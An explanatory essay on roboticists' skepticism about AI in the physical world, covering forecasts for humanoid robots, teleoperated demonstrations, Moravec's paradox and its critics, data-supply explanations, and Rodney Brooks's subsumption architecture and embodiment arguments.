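# Roboticists' skepticism about AI in the physical world

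## What roboticists doubt about AI in the physical world

Many roboticists (people who research, build or deploy robots) expect artificial intelligence (AI) to master physical work later than AI companies and investors say it will. Both sides agree that robots are already useful. According to Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World*, factories run millions of them, and consumers buy tens of millions a year to vacuum rugs and mow lawns. But each of those machines does one kind of job, usually in surroundings that suit it. The two sides disagree about general-purpose robots, especially humanoids, which are shaped roughly like people and would work in ordinary buildings, doing most of what people do there.

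Company leaders promise such machines within a few years. Elon Musk, whose car company Tesla is developing a humanoid called Optimus, told shareholders on December 3, 2026 that he expected "a very useful robot," made at scale, around the last quarter of 2027. He also predicted at least one robot in every American home, according to KSL's *Elon Musk's robot army would be his most ambitious plan yet*. Two weeks earlier, he had predicted that Optimus would be able to take out the trash, wash the dishes and put them away in 12 to 18 months, according to IT之家's *马斯克：预计未来12-18个月Optimus人形机器人能做家务劳动* (2026). Some banks are also hopeful, with Barclays forecasting a $200 billion market for humanoids by 2035 and Morgan Stanley forecasting $5 trillion by 2050.

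Rodney Brooks (2026), by contrast, predicts in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036." Brooks once led the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founded iRobot, the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In robotics, manipulation means moving and changing objects by contact, and dexterity is manipulation skilled enough to handle new objects, awkward grips and contact that the robot cannot see. "Deployable" limits the prediction to robots that customers use, and Brooks allows that their dexterity may improve markedly over the decade while staying far below a person's. If an Optimus robot slowly washed dishes in early 2028, Musk would have more or less kept his promise, but this would not refute Brooks's prediction.

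The two men's views of the current hardware are closer than their forecasts suggest. In October 2026, Musk told investors that Optimus's hands, durability and AI all still needed work, and that deliveries to other companies would start around the end of 2027, with industrial jobs first (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). In January, he had promised sales to the public by then (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt robot vacuum maker iRobot*).

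### How a robot picks up a mug

A robot is a body that a computer moves based on what its sensors measure. A robot arm is a chain of stiff segments connected by joints, and roboticists call each independent way it can move a degree of freedom. An arm commonly has six or seven. Each joint is moved by an actuator, which is a motor with gearing or another device that does the same job. Each degree of freedom adds to the cost of the robot. RJ Scaringe, who chairs the factory-robot company Mind Robotics, told CNN that his robots have no legs because every degree of freedom needs its own motor, gearbox and drive electronics. The current Optimus has 37 joints, according to IT之家.

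The arm ends in a gripper or a hand. A common type of gripper has two fingers that close in parallel; others use a suction cup. Two fingers can pinch the mug by its rim or handle. A hand with several jointed fingers could wrap around the mug, or turn it until the handle faces the right way, but it needs many more actuators in a small space.

Cameras show where the mug stands, and sensors in the joints measure their angles. Some robots also measure force at the wrist or pressure at the fingertips. The policy is the rule that turns these readings into the next movement. Engineers can write it by hand, as a program that finds the mug in the image, plans a path for the arm and closes the fingers with a set force. Or they can train a neural network on recorded examples. One recent kind of network, the vision-language-action model, takes camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the mug"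 and outputs robot movements. Much of the recent progress in robot hands comes from such models, according to *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can’t multitask*.

All of this runs in a control loop. Many times a second, the sensors take a reading, the policy computes a small movement, and the actuators carry it out. Each pass corrects the arm's aim a little as it approaches the mug. The problem changes when the fingers touch the mug, because the mug can then move too. It may slide or tip, and it weighs more if there is coffee in it. The fingers also block the camera's view of where they meet the handle. If the grip starts to slip, the policy has a fraction of a second to correct it, using only the remaining sensor readings.

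Dancing is simpler than most robot tasks because "the floor doesn't do anything," as Brian Machado, who runs the robot company Bracket Bot, told the newsletter Understanding AI (2026). A backflip is therefore poor evidence that a robot can clear a table. Karol Hausman, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, which trains AI models for robots, told the same newsletter that people, himself included, are bad at judging which robot feats are impressive, and that picking up a Coke can is very hard. Hans Moravec, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 1988 that it is easier to get a computer to match adults on intelligence tests than to give it a one-year-old's skill at walking and grasping.

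A person can also control the robot in place of the policy. In teleoperation, a remote operator watches the camera images and moves a controller, and the robot's arm follows. If the mug slips, the operator notices and tightens the grip. Success then shows that the joints, motors and gripper are good enough for the task, but not whether any policy could do it alone. Understanding AI judged that people were very probably controlling the Optimus robots that served drinks at a Tesla event in October 2024. If so, the event showed only that the robots' hardware was good enough to serve drinks.

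Companies use teleoperation to assist robots and collect training data, as well as for demonstrations. According to Fernholz in *He's the Godfather of Modern Robotics*, 1X Technologies has offered a $20,000 home robot with limited autonomy, and its employees are to help it by remote control while they teach it new tasks. Hausman explained in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task* that Physical Intelligence has to create its own data because no ready-made stock of robot actions exists. To train a robot to turn a sock inside out, the company's researchers teleoperated it through 176 successful examples, which produced about eight hours of data.

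In January 2026 Brooks complained that humanoid companies showed autonomous manipulation only on video, and that every demonstration before a live audience used teleoperation. A demonstration in March weakened that complaint a little, though it used a pair of robot arms and not a humanoid. The startup Generalist brought the arms to a conference run by the chipmaker Nvidia, where they took a phone out of its box and put it back, after a few days' preparation and no training in the hall. Several roboticists called it the best demonstration there.

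### Four claims that need different evidence

People who argue about robots often conflate four claims: that a robot can do a task once, that it can do the task dependably for a customer, that robots will change the economy by some date, and that software-only AI, which does cognitive work through computers without a robot body, will also come late. A typical skeptic, judging by those who publish, accepts that robots can do a growing list of tasks once, but denies that general-purpose robots will be dependable by the dates companies give, and therefore that they will transform the economy soon after. Skeptics disagree with each other about when software-only AI will come.

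A company needs one honest demonstration to show that a robot can do something once. The demonstration for the mug could use a familiar mug in a familiar spot under good light. Outsiders can't easily check whether a demonstration is honest. Newman (2026), in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, warns that a video may show the one success in a hundred attempts, or a scene arranged to avoid whatever the robot cannot yet handle. Even so, skeptics acknowledge substantial progress. The roboticists Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins critically compare today's learned manipulation to self-driving cars in 2015, but they also write that "there is a real breakthrough."

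Roboticists mostly doubt that robots can work dependably once deployed, meaning in regular use by a customer at a known failure rate and cost. A café, for example, would want a robot that can pick up any mug on any table, thousands of times, unsupervised, and its owner would want to know how many mugs it breaks in a month. Rivière and Denain, of the research institute Epoch AI, reviewed robots task by task and found that navigation was in commercial use but most industrial and household tasks were not. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, told The Robot Report in 2025 that robots are advancing quickly, "but not that quickly," when asked about Elon Musk's claim that they would surpass human surgeons within five years.

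Other roboticists expect dependable robots soon. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Sergey Levine, a well-known robot-learning researcher and another co-founder of Physical Intelligence, gave 2030 as his median estimate for robots that run households entirely on their own. Brooks predicts that robot hands will still be pathetic in 2036, and a robot with such hands probably couldn't run a household, so at least one of them should turn out to be wrong. Pras Velagapudi, chief technology officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, raised a different objection to Brooks, telling Fernholz that general-purpose robots can be valuable without human-level dexterity. If that is right, Brooks could be correct about hands and still underestimate the commercial value of these robots. Brooks does expect plenty of useful robots, but he expects them to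 have wheels, in some cases three arms, and to be built for particular jobs.

The economic claim also involves factories, supply chains and customers. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks argues that people confuse the speeds of research, hype, deployment and economic change. He estimates that software typically takes 20 years or more to spread at scale, that hardware takes longer, and that technologies that reshaped the world economy needed over 50 years of continuous large-scale use to do so. His evidence is a few histories he chose himself, such as Linux and the self-driving car, and a different selection might give shorter times. When a reader suggested that the cycles were getting shorter, he answered that people always think this time is different, but that does not settle whether they are getting shorter.

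The near dates look doubtful on arithmetic alone. Brooks cites a humanoid company's chief executive who expects robots in 10 percent of American households, or about 13 million homes, by 2030. Tesla has designed its new production line to make a million robots a year, so at full speed the line would take 13 years to supply those homes. Lambert reports that Musk expects to need at least another year to reach that speed. In November 2026 the factory was making a few hundred robots a week, all for Tesla's own use.

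Newman observes that virtually all the visible progress in AI has come in knowledge work, which can be done inside a computer. A person can accept that and still think robots are hard. Theophile Gervet, president of the robotics startup Genesis AI, calls manipulation the core unsolved problem of his field, but he expects general-purpose AI companies to solve long-range planning for him. Brooks goes further and treats the replacement of office workers by large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as the same kind of hype as the replacement of manual workers by humanoids. He told Fernholz that humans will not create intelligence artificially for another 300 years. The difficulty of handling a mug is not enough to support these broader claims, because software has no fingers to wear out and, as Brooks himself notes, an extra copy of a program costs nothing to make.

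### Two explanations for the doubt

The people who build robots are more doubtful than the people who fund them, and one explanation is that they have learned from experience how much work it takes to ship a robot. Aaron Edsinger, once a graduate student working on humanoids, asked Brooks for advice on starting a company. Brooks told him to picture shipping a robot as a sheet of graph paper on which his dissertation had colored in a single square. The other squares were reliability, manufacturing and the like. Brooks had done more of this work than most. He began building humanoids in 1992, and his company Rethink Robotics later delivered thousands of robots with humanlike upper bodies to factories, where one of the robots ran for 35,236 hours. If experience like this is the source of the doubt, outsiders can learn something from it that they could not learn from videos, and they should lengthen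 their forecasts.

The rival explanation is that robotics fell behind the latest work in deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. On this view, roboticists learned to expect slow progress while using older methods, and that lesson no longer holds. Something similar happened around 2012, when, by Brooks's account, deep learning "unexpectedly crushed many other approaches to computer vision." Long experience with those approaches would have been a bad guide to what came next. Chris Paxton, an AI and robotics researcher, rejected Brooks's 2025 essay against humanoids.

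In *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does*, however, Brooks (2026) credits neural networks and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) with "tremendous success after success." He adds that their progress may stall, as steam power's did around 1900, and that nobody knows when. That is probably true of any technology. But a possible stall at an unknown date gives no reason to prefer a forecast of 2040 to one of 2030, so his case for long timelines has to rest on narrower arguments, such as his complaint that companies are training robots on the wrong data.

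There has already been a small test of the two explanations. In September 2025, Benjie Holson, a roboticist formerly at Google X and now at OpenAI, published a list of 15 manipulation tasks, including opening doors, making a peanut butter sandwich and peeling an orange. Most would be trivial for an eight-year-old, but he thought they would push the state of the art. Three and a half months later, Physical Intelligence had demonstrated 10 of them. Holson called the speed "wild," which suggests that even a practitioner who understood the difficulties had expected slower progress. Yet the robots succeeded in only 52 percent of attempts, and on almost every task they took four to ten times as long as a person. Anyone who had relied on a roboticist's caution would have expected the demonstrations to take longer, but would so far have been about right on dependability. In January 2026, Holson published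 a harder list, which includes making a bed, hammering a nail and catching an egg without breaking it. By September, Understanding AI knew of no announced solution to any of them.

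## Moravec's paradox

The best-known general argument for expecting capable robots to arrive late is Moravec's paradox, the claim that skills easy for people, such as seeing and moving, are hard for machines, and vice versa. It is named after Hans Moravec, who compared computers with one-year-olds in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He called it "difficult or impossible" to give machines a small child's perception and mobility, but did not think the difficulty was permanent. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he argued that AI improves about as fast as researchers get faster computers, and he expected computers to keep getting faster.

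Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, came to a similar view while building a robot in the late 1960s. He and Seymour Papert wanted a mechanical hand and a television camera to build towers from children's blocks. In *Easy Things Are Hard*, from his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, he recalled that this took several years and hundreds of small programs. Some found the edges of the blocks, others recognized the hand, and others used touch to check that a block was where it appeared to be. The robot also needed a way to avoid reusing blocks that were already in the tower. Minsky's *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982) recounts that logic had been much easier, and that by 1956 Allen Newell and two colleagues had a program that proved theorems college students found hard. Minsky wrote that "we're least aware of what our minds do best." He thought people misjudge how hard such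 tasks are because they notice their mental processes mainly when those processes fail.

The psychologist Steven Pinker summarized the paradox in 1994: "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard." From this he predicted that stock analysts, petrochemical engineers and parole board members would be in danger of losing their jobs to machines, while gardeners, receptionists and cooks would be safe for decades.

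That is a bolder claim than Moravec's sentence about computers and one-year-olds, which accurately described AI up to the 1980s. It would take much more evidence to show that the pattern is a law, so that across all tasks the ones easiest for people are the hardest for AI. Anyone who uses the pattern to forecast the order in which AI will take over tasks also needs a reason to think it will last, and Moravec based his on evolution.

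### Why easy skills might be hard to copy

Moravec's argument has three premises, though he left the last one mostly unstated:

1. Old skills are highly optimized, because natural selection has had a very long time to improve them.
2. Highly optimized skills feel effortless to the people who have them.
3. Highly optimized skills are hard for engineers to copy.

Moravec concluded that the skills people find effortless are hard to build into machines, while abstract thought is easier. He guessed that abstract thought was less than 100,000 years old, and argued that it seems difficult only because people have not had time to get good at it.

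All three premises have exceptions. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, points out in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024) that computers exchange information far faster than people can, even though communication is an old skill. The conclusion also needs the converse of the second premise. Even if every highly optimized skill feels effortless, some effortless skills may owe little to evolution. A literate adult reads a street sign without effort, though writing is only about 5,000 years old. The third premise fails whenever engineers can do the job another way. Robot vacuum cleaners move on wheels, and a neural network can learn a skill from examples without anyone understanding how the brain does it.

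Moravec's argument also assumes that reasoning is easy for machines, and his evidence for that was thin. He praised programs such as STRIPS, a planner from the 1970s that could work out how to stack blocks. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a January 2026 essay for the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Princeton University computer scientist Arvind Narayanan replies that such programs worked only in narrow domains with fully specified rules and quickly failed on real problems. He suspects that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine could learn without the older abilities underneath it. Moravec had partly conceded this when he wrote that reasoning works only because much older sensorimotor knowledge supports it.

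### What evolution may have optimized

Erdil also links the paradox to evolution but has a different view of what evolution improved. The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. If each stores one byte, the brain holds about 100 terabytes. Erdil puts the human genome at about 400 megabytes, which is far too small to specify the brain's weights, the strengths of those connections. (Three billion base pairs at two bits each would come to 750 megabytes, but the brain would still hold more than 100,000 times as much.) The genome has room only for the brain's general layout, its method of learning and some basic instincts, so a person has to learn the rest.

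Erdil then estimates how much computation this learning takes. He counts each firing of a synapse as roughly one arithmetic operation:

10¹⁴ synapses × 1 to 100 firings per second = 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second

That is about the speed of one H100, an Nvidia AI chip. A 30-year-old has lived for about a billion (10⁹) seconds, so their brain has performed 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations in learning everything it knows. Erdil judges that leading AI systems had already matched or passed these figures by the end of 2024, and had learned from far more data than a person takes in. If their learning methods were as good as the brain's, they would have been superhuman. They were not, so the brain must learn some things much more efficiently. Erdil expects its advantage to be largest for skills that are both old and valuable for survival and reproduction, mainly perception and movement. The inference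 is plausible, but the figures are rough, and they leave out the hundreds of millions of years of selection that produced the brain's learning method.

Erdil identifies such skills by looking at how much people differ in ability. He notes that nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as another person's, but one mathematician could easily be ten times as productive as another. He thinks people call a task hard when the best performers far outdo the average person, so tasks that people do about equally well look easy. He therefore predicts that, for equal training time, AI will first automate the tasks at which the best people are furthest ahead of the median. His candidates for early automation are the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, art that needs no motor skill, and parts of senior management. He expects the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons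 to be automated later.

Readers who commented on Erdil's essay disagreed about this marker. One pointed to Olympic gymnasts and professional basketball players, whose movements hardly anyone could match, however much they trained. Another replied that those sports, unlike walking and running, are not old skills. An ordinary 30-year-old could walk a marathon in about nine hours, only 4.5 times the record, whereas 4.5 times as much thinking time would not let an ordinary player beat the best at chess. But this compares finishing time in a marathon with winning at chess, and someone who needs nine hours for a marathon will never win one either.

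*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) applied Erdil's ideas to about 19,000 tasks from a US government database of occupations. Management, science and engineering jobs scored as the most exposed to automation, and maintenance, farming and construction jobs as the least. The scores came from three language models, which rated each task against written criteria such as variation between workers. The results show what Erdil's theory implies for the labor market, but they are not an independent test of it.

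### How leaving tasks out can create the paradox

Narayanan's main objection is that nobody has ever tested the paradox. A test would measure how hard each task in a sample is for people and for AI. He argues that researchers instead think of the tasks that interest them. They overlook tasks that are easy for both people and AI, such as playing tic-tac-toe or measuring the brightness of an image, because they find them boring, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or hit songs, because they see little hope of progress. That leaves the tasks on which people and machines differ.

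An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. The table scores eight tasks from 1 (very easy) to 10 (very hard).

| Task | Difficulty for people | Difficulty for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tell which of two photos is brighter | 1 | 2 |
| Play tic-tac-toe | 2 | 1 |
| Pick up any mug from any table | 1 | 8 |
| Play soccer in a park | 2 | 9 |
| Multiply two ten-digit numbers | 8 | 1 |
| Play chess at master level | 9 | 2 |
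| Pick next year's hit songs | 8 | 9 |
| Predict next month's stock prices | 9 | 8 |

A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise together in a straight line, and −1 means that one falls in a straight line as the other rises. Across all eight tasks the correlation is exactly zero, so knowing how easy a task is for people doesn't help predict how hard it is for AI. If the first two tasks are excluded as boring and the last two as hopeless, the same scores give a correlation of −0.96 for the remaining four, which is almost exactly the pattern Moravec's paradox describes.

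An earlier blog post, *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic*, made much the same argument and guessed that the true correlation was close to zero. Researchers still tend to notice the surprising cases. *CogToM* (2026) tested language models on reasoning about other people's thoughts and found that, on most kinds of task, the models' accuracy roughly matched how often human experts agreed with each other. It mentions Moravec's paradox only for a cluster of tasks on which the experts agreed completely and the models scored below 30 percent.

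Researchers who measured difficulty for both people and AI have mostly found that, within one kind of work, tasks that are harder for people are also harder for AI. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) compared people with three AI models on five families of puzzles, including mazes, Sudoku and Minesweeper. Within a family, the puzzles that were harder for people were usually harder for the models too, with average correlations of 0.59 to 0.72. The correlations between models were about as high.

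The gaps between kinds of work are much larger. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, compared systems by the longest tasks they could complete with a 50% success rate, measuring length by how long a person would take. The best systems managed tasks of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in software, mathematics and science questions. On tasks that required operating a computer through its screen, the figure was 40 to 100 times shorter. By May 2026, the software figure had risen so far that METR warned its tests could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

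In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of 108 realistic computer tasks, AI did worse on tasks that take people longer, but it also struggled with many short ones. The paper counted a task as hard for AI if five models earned less than 30 percent of the available credit on average. Of the tasks that would take a skilled person over two hours, 76 percent were hard for AI, compared with 44 percent of those that would take under half an hour. But only 11 percent of the short tasks were easy for AI. The models were weak at fast perception and movement even without a robot body. In one task, a pop-up window kept moving across the screen. A person would close it without thinking, but the models worked from occasional screenshots and clicked where the button had been.

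Such weaknesses can shrink quickly. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?* reported that AI scored a little over 40 percent and people about 73 percent on the first version of OSWorld, whose tasks took people about two minutes. By June 2026 the best models scored 79 to 83 percent.

The paradox therefore looks false as a law about all tasks, or at least depends on which tasks someone counts. This objection applies less to Erdil's version, because he says that difficulty for people and difficulty for AI correlate weakly at best, so he does not need the negative correlation that selection produces. He also starts from the age of a skill and how much people vary in it, which anyone can estimate without looking at what AI can do. But variation can be misleading for tasks that researchers ignore. Almost all adults play tic-tac-toe equally well, which should make it hard to automate early, yet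 a beginner can program it in an afternoon. Erdil does call variation only one signal among many. His reasoning is also partly circular, because he thinks the brain is especially good at learning to see and move partly on the grounds that AI has been bad at both, though he grants that this evidence is not decisive.

### What became of the easy problems

Pinker listed four things that a four-year-old does effortlessly but that engineers had found extremely hard to make machines do: recognizing a face, lifting a pencil, walking across a room and answering a question. Thirty-two years later, machines do three of them well.

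Image recognition, including face recognition, came first, thanks to the deep-learning breakthrough of around 2012. According to Narayanan, researchers had largely worked out the ideas behind deep learning in the 1980s, before Moravec's book appeared, but had not yet run it on fast graphics chips. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, also credits huge datasets from the web and better training methods. Object recognition came about a decade before fluent chatbots. On the evolutionary argument it should have come later, because seeing is about as old and as optimized as any human skill, while language is far newer. Recognizing objects is only part of seeing, but Narayanan observes that people no longer cite computer vision as an example of the paradox. They now cite robotics most often, and he warns that a breakthrough could come there too.

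Machines next became able to answer questions. As late as 2021, Mitchell listed conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, and ChatGPT appeared the following year. Walking has also become much easier for robots, and some now run long races and do backflips. Evolutionary age cannot explain why robots learned to run before they could reliably lift a pencil, since legs are much older than hands. Brian Machado's remark about dancing robots explains this better, because the floor doesn't move the way a pencil does.

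Folding laundry still fits the paradox, as does mathematics. Robots have folded laundry in demonstrations, but most household tasks have not progressed beyond that stage. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong author djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. In 1988, most people would probably have dismissed a forecast that AI would progress faster in research mathematics than in folding laundry, but so far that forecast would have been right.

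Pinker's own forecast was less accurate. Cooks still have their jobs, but automated phone systems took over much of the receptionist's work, and stock analysts and engineers were not replaced first. Even if he had predicted the order correctly, he would not have known when each job would be automated.

Narayanan doubts that reasoning is easy for AI. In January 2026 he wrote that AI reasoning able to replace human experts in open-ended domains, such as law or scientific research, was "still very much unsolved." He suggested that one cause might be a lack of verifiers, which are quick and accurate ways to check an answer. This year's results support his suggestion about verifiers more than his claim that the problem is unsolved. Computers can check a mathematical proof. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI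 agents look for ways to reduce ten measurable faults in small language models. This was real research, but the agents had a score to aim for, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

Models do worse when only an expert can judge the answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two research proposals. The best model agreed with experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people. Long office work was also hard for models in mid-2026, when the best one fully completed only about 21 percent of the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*. Narayanan's verdict is now too strong for research with a measurable goal, but it still holds for much professional judgment.

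### Data supply as a rival explanation

A much simpler theory, that AI first learns whatever has plenty of training data, predicts nearly the same order of automation. The web holds enormous amounts of text, code and photographs, but almost no recordings of robot hands at work. Someone who knew only that could have guessed that programming would be automated before plumbing. Erdil includes data in his own account, and in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025) he adds the cost of reward signals, the feedback that tells a system in training whether an attempt succeeded.

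Where the two explanations disagree, the one based on data and feedback has mostly been more accurate. Vision is an old skill in evolutionary terms, but AI learned it early, with millions of photographs to train on. Walking is also old, but engineers can easily give a robot a lot of practice in simulation. Judging research proposals is a new skill with little feedback, and models are still poor at it. Senior management will be another test. Managers vary widely in ability, and Erdil thinks this makes parts of their work an early candidate for automation, but he expects the shortage of data there to be particularly severe.

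Unlike data supply, evolution explains why people need so little data to learn. A toddler learns to pick up unfamiliar objects without watching thousands of hours of examples, most likely because people inherit a method of learning. Engineers can try to make up for the lack of such a method with more data, as they did for vision.

Forecasts about robots depend heavily on which obstacle is the main one. Nobody can rerun a billion years of evolution, but companies can pay people to record robot data, generate it in simulation or look for learning methods that need less of it. If data is the main obstacle, robots should lag behind software for as long as the shortage lasts, and how long ago a skill evolved doesn't help predict how long that will be.

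## Embodiment and what roboticists make of language models

Some roboticists think robots will not catch up just because companies record more data, since a machine has to learn partly by having a body and acting with it. Rodney Brooks made the best-known case for giving AI a body in a series of papers from 1986 to 1991, when most AI programs reasoned about written descriptions of the world. Language models have since become a test of that case, because they learned from text and images, without a body, and in 2026 some of them became surprisingly good at controlling robots.

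### Robots without a central model

*On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) reports that in the mid-1980s most AI researchers thought a mobile robot needed three systems: one to turn camera or sonar readings into a model of the world, one to make a plan from the model, and one to carry out the plan. But if someone moves a chair while the robot is planning, the plan no longer matches the room.

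Brooks proposed a different design, the subsumption architecture, in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986). He divided the control system into layers that each produce a complete behavior, such as avoiding objects. Each layer consists of simple modules that run simultaneously and exchange small messages. Engineers get the lowest layer working and then add the next one on top. A higher layer can suppress a lower one by replacing its output, but the lower layer keeps running. In a 1985 memo with the same title, Brooks listed eight behaviors from the bottom up: avoid objects, wander, explore, build maps, monitor changes, identify objects, plan changes to the world, and reason about how objects behave.

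His first robot of this kind, Allen, had the bottom three. It measured distances with a ring of sonars, which time the echoes of sound pulses. Brooks described its layers in his 1990 paper *Elephants Don't Play Chess*:

- Avoid: Each sonar reading counts as a push away from whatever reflected the sound, and the push weakens with the square of the distance. The robot moves in the direction of the combined push. A separate reflex stops it if something is right in front.
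- Wander: About every ten seconds, this layer picks a random direction. It adds that direction to the push from nearby objects, and the sum replaces the avoid layer's own command.
- Explore: This layer picks a distant place and substitutes the direction of that place for the random one. It also measures how far the wheels have turned, to check where the robot has actually gone.

Suppose Allen is heading for the end of a corridor with a chair ahead, 45 degrees to its left. In this example, with invented numbers, the explore layer's command has a strength of 1, and the chair's push is 0.5 divided by the square of its distance in meters. At two meters, the push is 0.125, which turns the robot about 6 degrees to the right. At one meter, the push is 0.5 and the turn is about 29 degrees. If a person then steps in front of the robot, the reflex stops it without waiting for the other layers. Once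 the way is clear, the explore layer calculates from the wheels that the robot has drifted off course and sends a corrected heading. The robot passes the chair without identifying it as a chair or recording where it stood.

Brooks concluded that intelligence does not need a central model of the world, a single description that every part of the system consults. A robot can keep looking at the world instead. Brooks called the world "its own best model" because it is never out of date. Another robot from his laboratory, Herbert, collected soda cans in this way. The arm's controller monitored the wheels and began to reach when they stopped turning, without any message from the part of Herbert that found cans.

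The cognitive scientist David Kirsh replied to Brooks in *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?* (1991). He agreed that a startling amount of behavior can work without concepts, the general ideas that let a creature treat different things as the same and think about them when they are absent. But he argued that Brooks's approach works only where the surroundings contain enough cues to settle what to do next. People need information their surroundings don't provide when they estimate how much paper a package needs, follow a new recipe or guess what another person will do. Concepts also let people apply what they learned in one situation to another.

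Later robots support Kirsh on this point. The early Roombas from Brooks's company vacuumed floors without a map, but later models build one. Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *HomeBody*, gave a humanoid a lasting memory of the places it had seen and let a language model direct it. When someone asked for medicine that was out of view, the robot located it from stored images, which Allen's three layers could not have done. Brooks now writes that robots caring for people will need to know what has changed since yesterday and what is likely to change tomorrow. Such a robot would need some model of the world, though perhaps not a central one.

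### Situated and embodied

Brooks also distinguished two ways in which a machine can be in the world. By his 1991 definitions, which Brooks repeated in January 2026, a robot is situated if it does not deal with abstract descriptions and "the here and now of the world" directly influences its behavior. It is embodied if it has a body and experiences the world directly, so that its actions immediately affect what it senses. A machine can be one without the other, as he illustrated in 2026 with four examples:

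| Machine | Situated | Embodied |
|---|---|---|
| A running program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers | No | No |
| A robot that someone throws into the air, and that moves its limbs to stop itself spinning before a net catches it | No | Yes |
| A robot with a face that talks with a person and responds to how the person speaks and moves | Yes | Not really |
| A warehouse robot that avoids people and that anyone can steer with a light touch, however much it is carrying | Yes | Yes |

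The falling robot senses only its own motion, so nothing in its surroundings can influence what it does. The talking robot has a physical presence, but it exchanges no forces with anything around it. Brooks complained, in what he called the most important sentence of his essay, that current training methods ignore or cancel out a robot's forces and inertia. He thinks this reduces robots to being merely situated, "just apps with legs and arms."

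A chatbot is neither situated nor embodied, because it works on descriptions. A language model that controls a robot is harder to classify. It can use a body, but if it takes half a minute to choose each movement, the robot's surroundings may have changed before it moves. Brooks worries about robots that are situated but not embodied, but a robot controlled by a slow language model might not be properly situated either.

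### What a body might be needed for

People who say that AI needs a body can mean several things. The intelligence thesis, the boldest, is that nothing without a body can be intelligent. The meaning thesis is that a machine without a body might manipulate words skillfully but could not learn what they mean. The skill thesis is that a machine needs a body only for physical skills, such as washing dishes. Someone who accepts only the skill thesis has no reason to expect AI to struggle with writing software or proving theorems.

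In 1990 Brooks argued that an intelligent system must have its representations grounded in the physical world, which commits him to something close to the two bolder claims. Alan Turing had considered the idea in 1948. As Brooks recounts in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Turing thought a machine should "roam the countryside" to find things out for itself, but that this was too hard with the technology of the day.

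The thesis that an intelligent machine needs a body of its own has fared badly. Programs without bodies have helped to settle dozens of well-known open problems in mathematics this year. Defenders could reply that the programs learned from people, who have bodies. That may be true, but it abandons the thesis that the machine needs its own. They could also reply that mathematics isn't real intelligence, but then the disagreement is mostly about how to use the word "intelligence".

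The meaning thesis is more plausible. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared a computer to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them refers to. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem and proposed solving it by connecting some symbols to things through the senses.

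David Chalmers, a philosopher at New York University, argued against a requirement of this kind in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023). He imagined a "pure thinker," a being that can think but has never been able to sense anything. Such a being might do arithmetic and logic, and reflect on its own existence. It might be unable to have some thoughts, such as what red looks like, but it could still have others. If pure thinkers are possible, a language model's lack of senses does not prove that it has no thoughts or understanding.

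Chalmers's argument is about what is possible, so it does not settle whether any actual language model thinks. It also does not explain how a pure thinker would learn, which is the problem that stopped Harnad's learner. The most advanced language models of 2026 are an imperfect test of either view because they take in images as well as text. This gives them something like sight, although they learned without moving or touching anything.

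### What roboticists say about language models

Brooks, who had argued for 35 years that intelligence depends on experience in the real world, admits that language models surprised him. In September 2025 he wrote that they had become proficient with "none of the long expected grounding in experience in the real world," and that this was "head spinning for most researchers, including me."

He still considers the models poor sources of information. He says they have learned which word is likely to come next, so they produce something that "sounds like an answer" whether or not it is true. When he first used ChatGPT, he wanted to adapt a programming tool to a new Apple chip. It gave him detailed instructions for using functions that had convincing names but didn't exist. He predicts that for the decade to 2036, language models will need "lots of mechanism to keep them boxed in" to be useful,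 and says that for most purposes nobody has invented those mechanisms yet.

"Sounds like an answer" is out of date as a general description of the models of 2026. A proof that merely sounded right would fail a computer check, and many of this year's AI proofs have passed one. But a proof checker is a kind of box, and so are the tests a coding assistant runs on its own code, so these successes fit Brooks's prediction. He counts coding assistants as real progress in a narrow field. The prediction is hard to refute, though, because almost every useful product has some checks around it.

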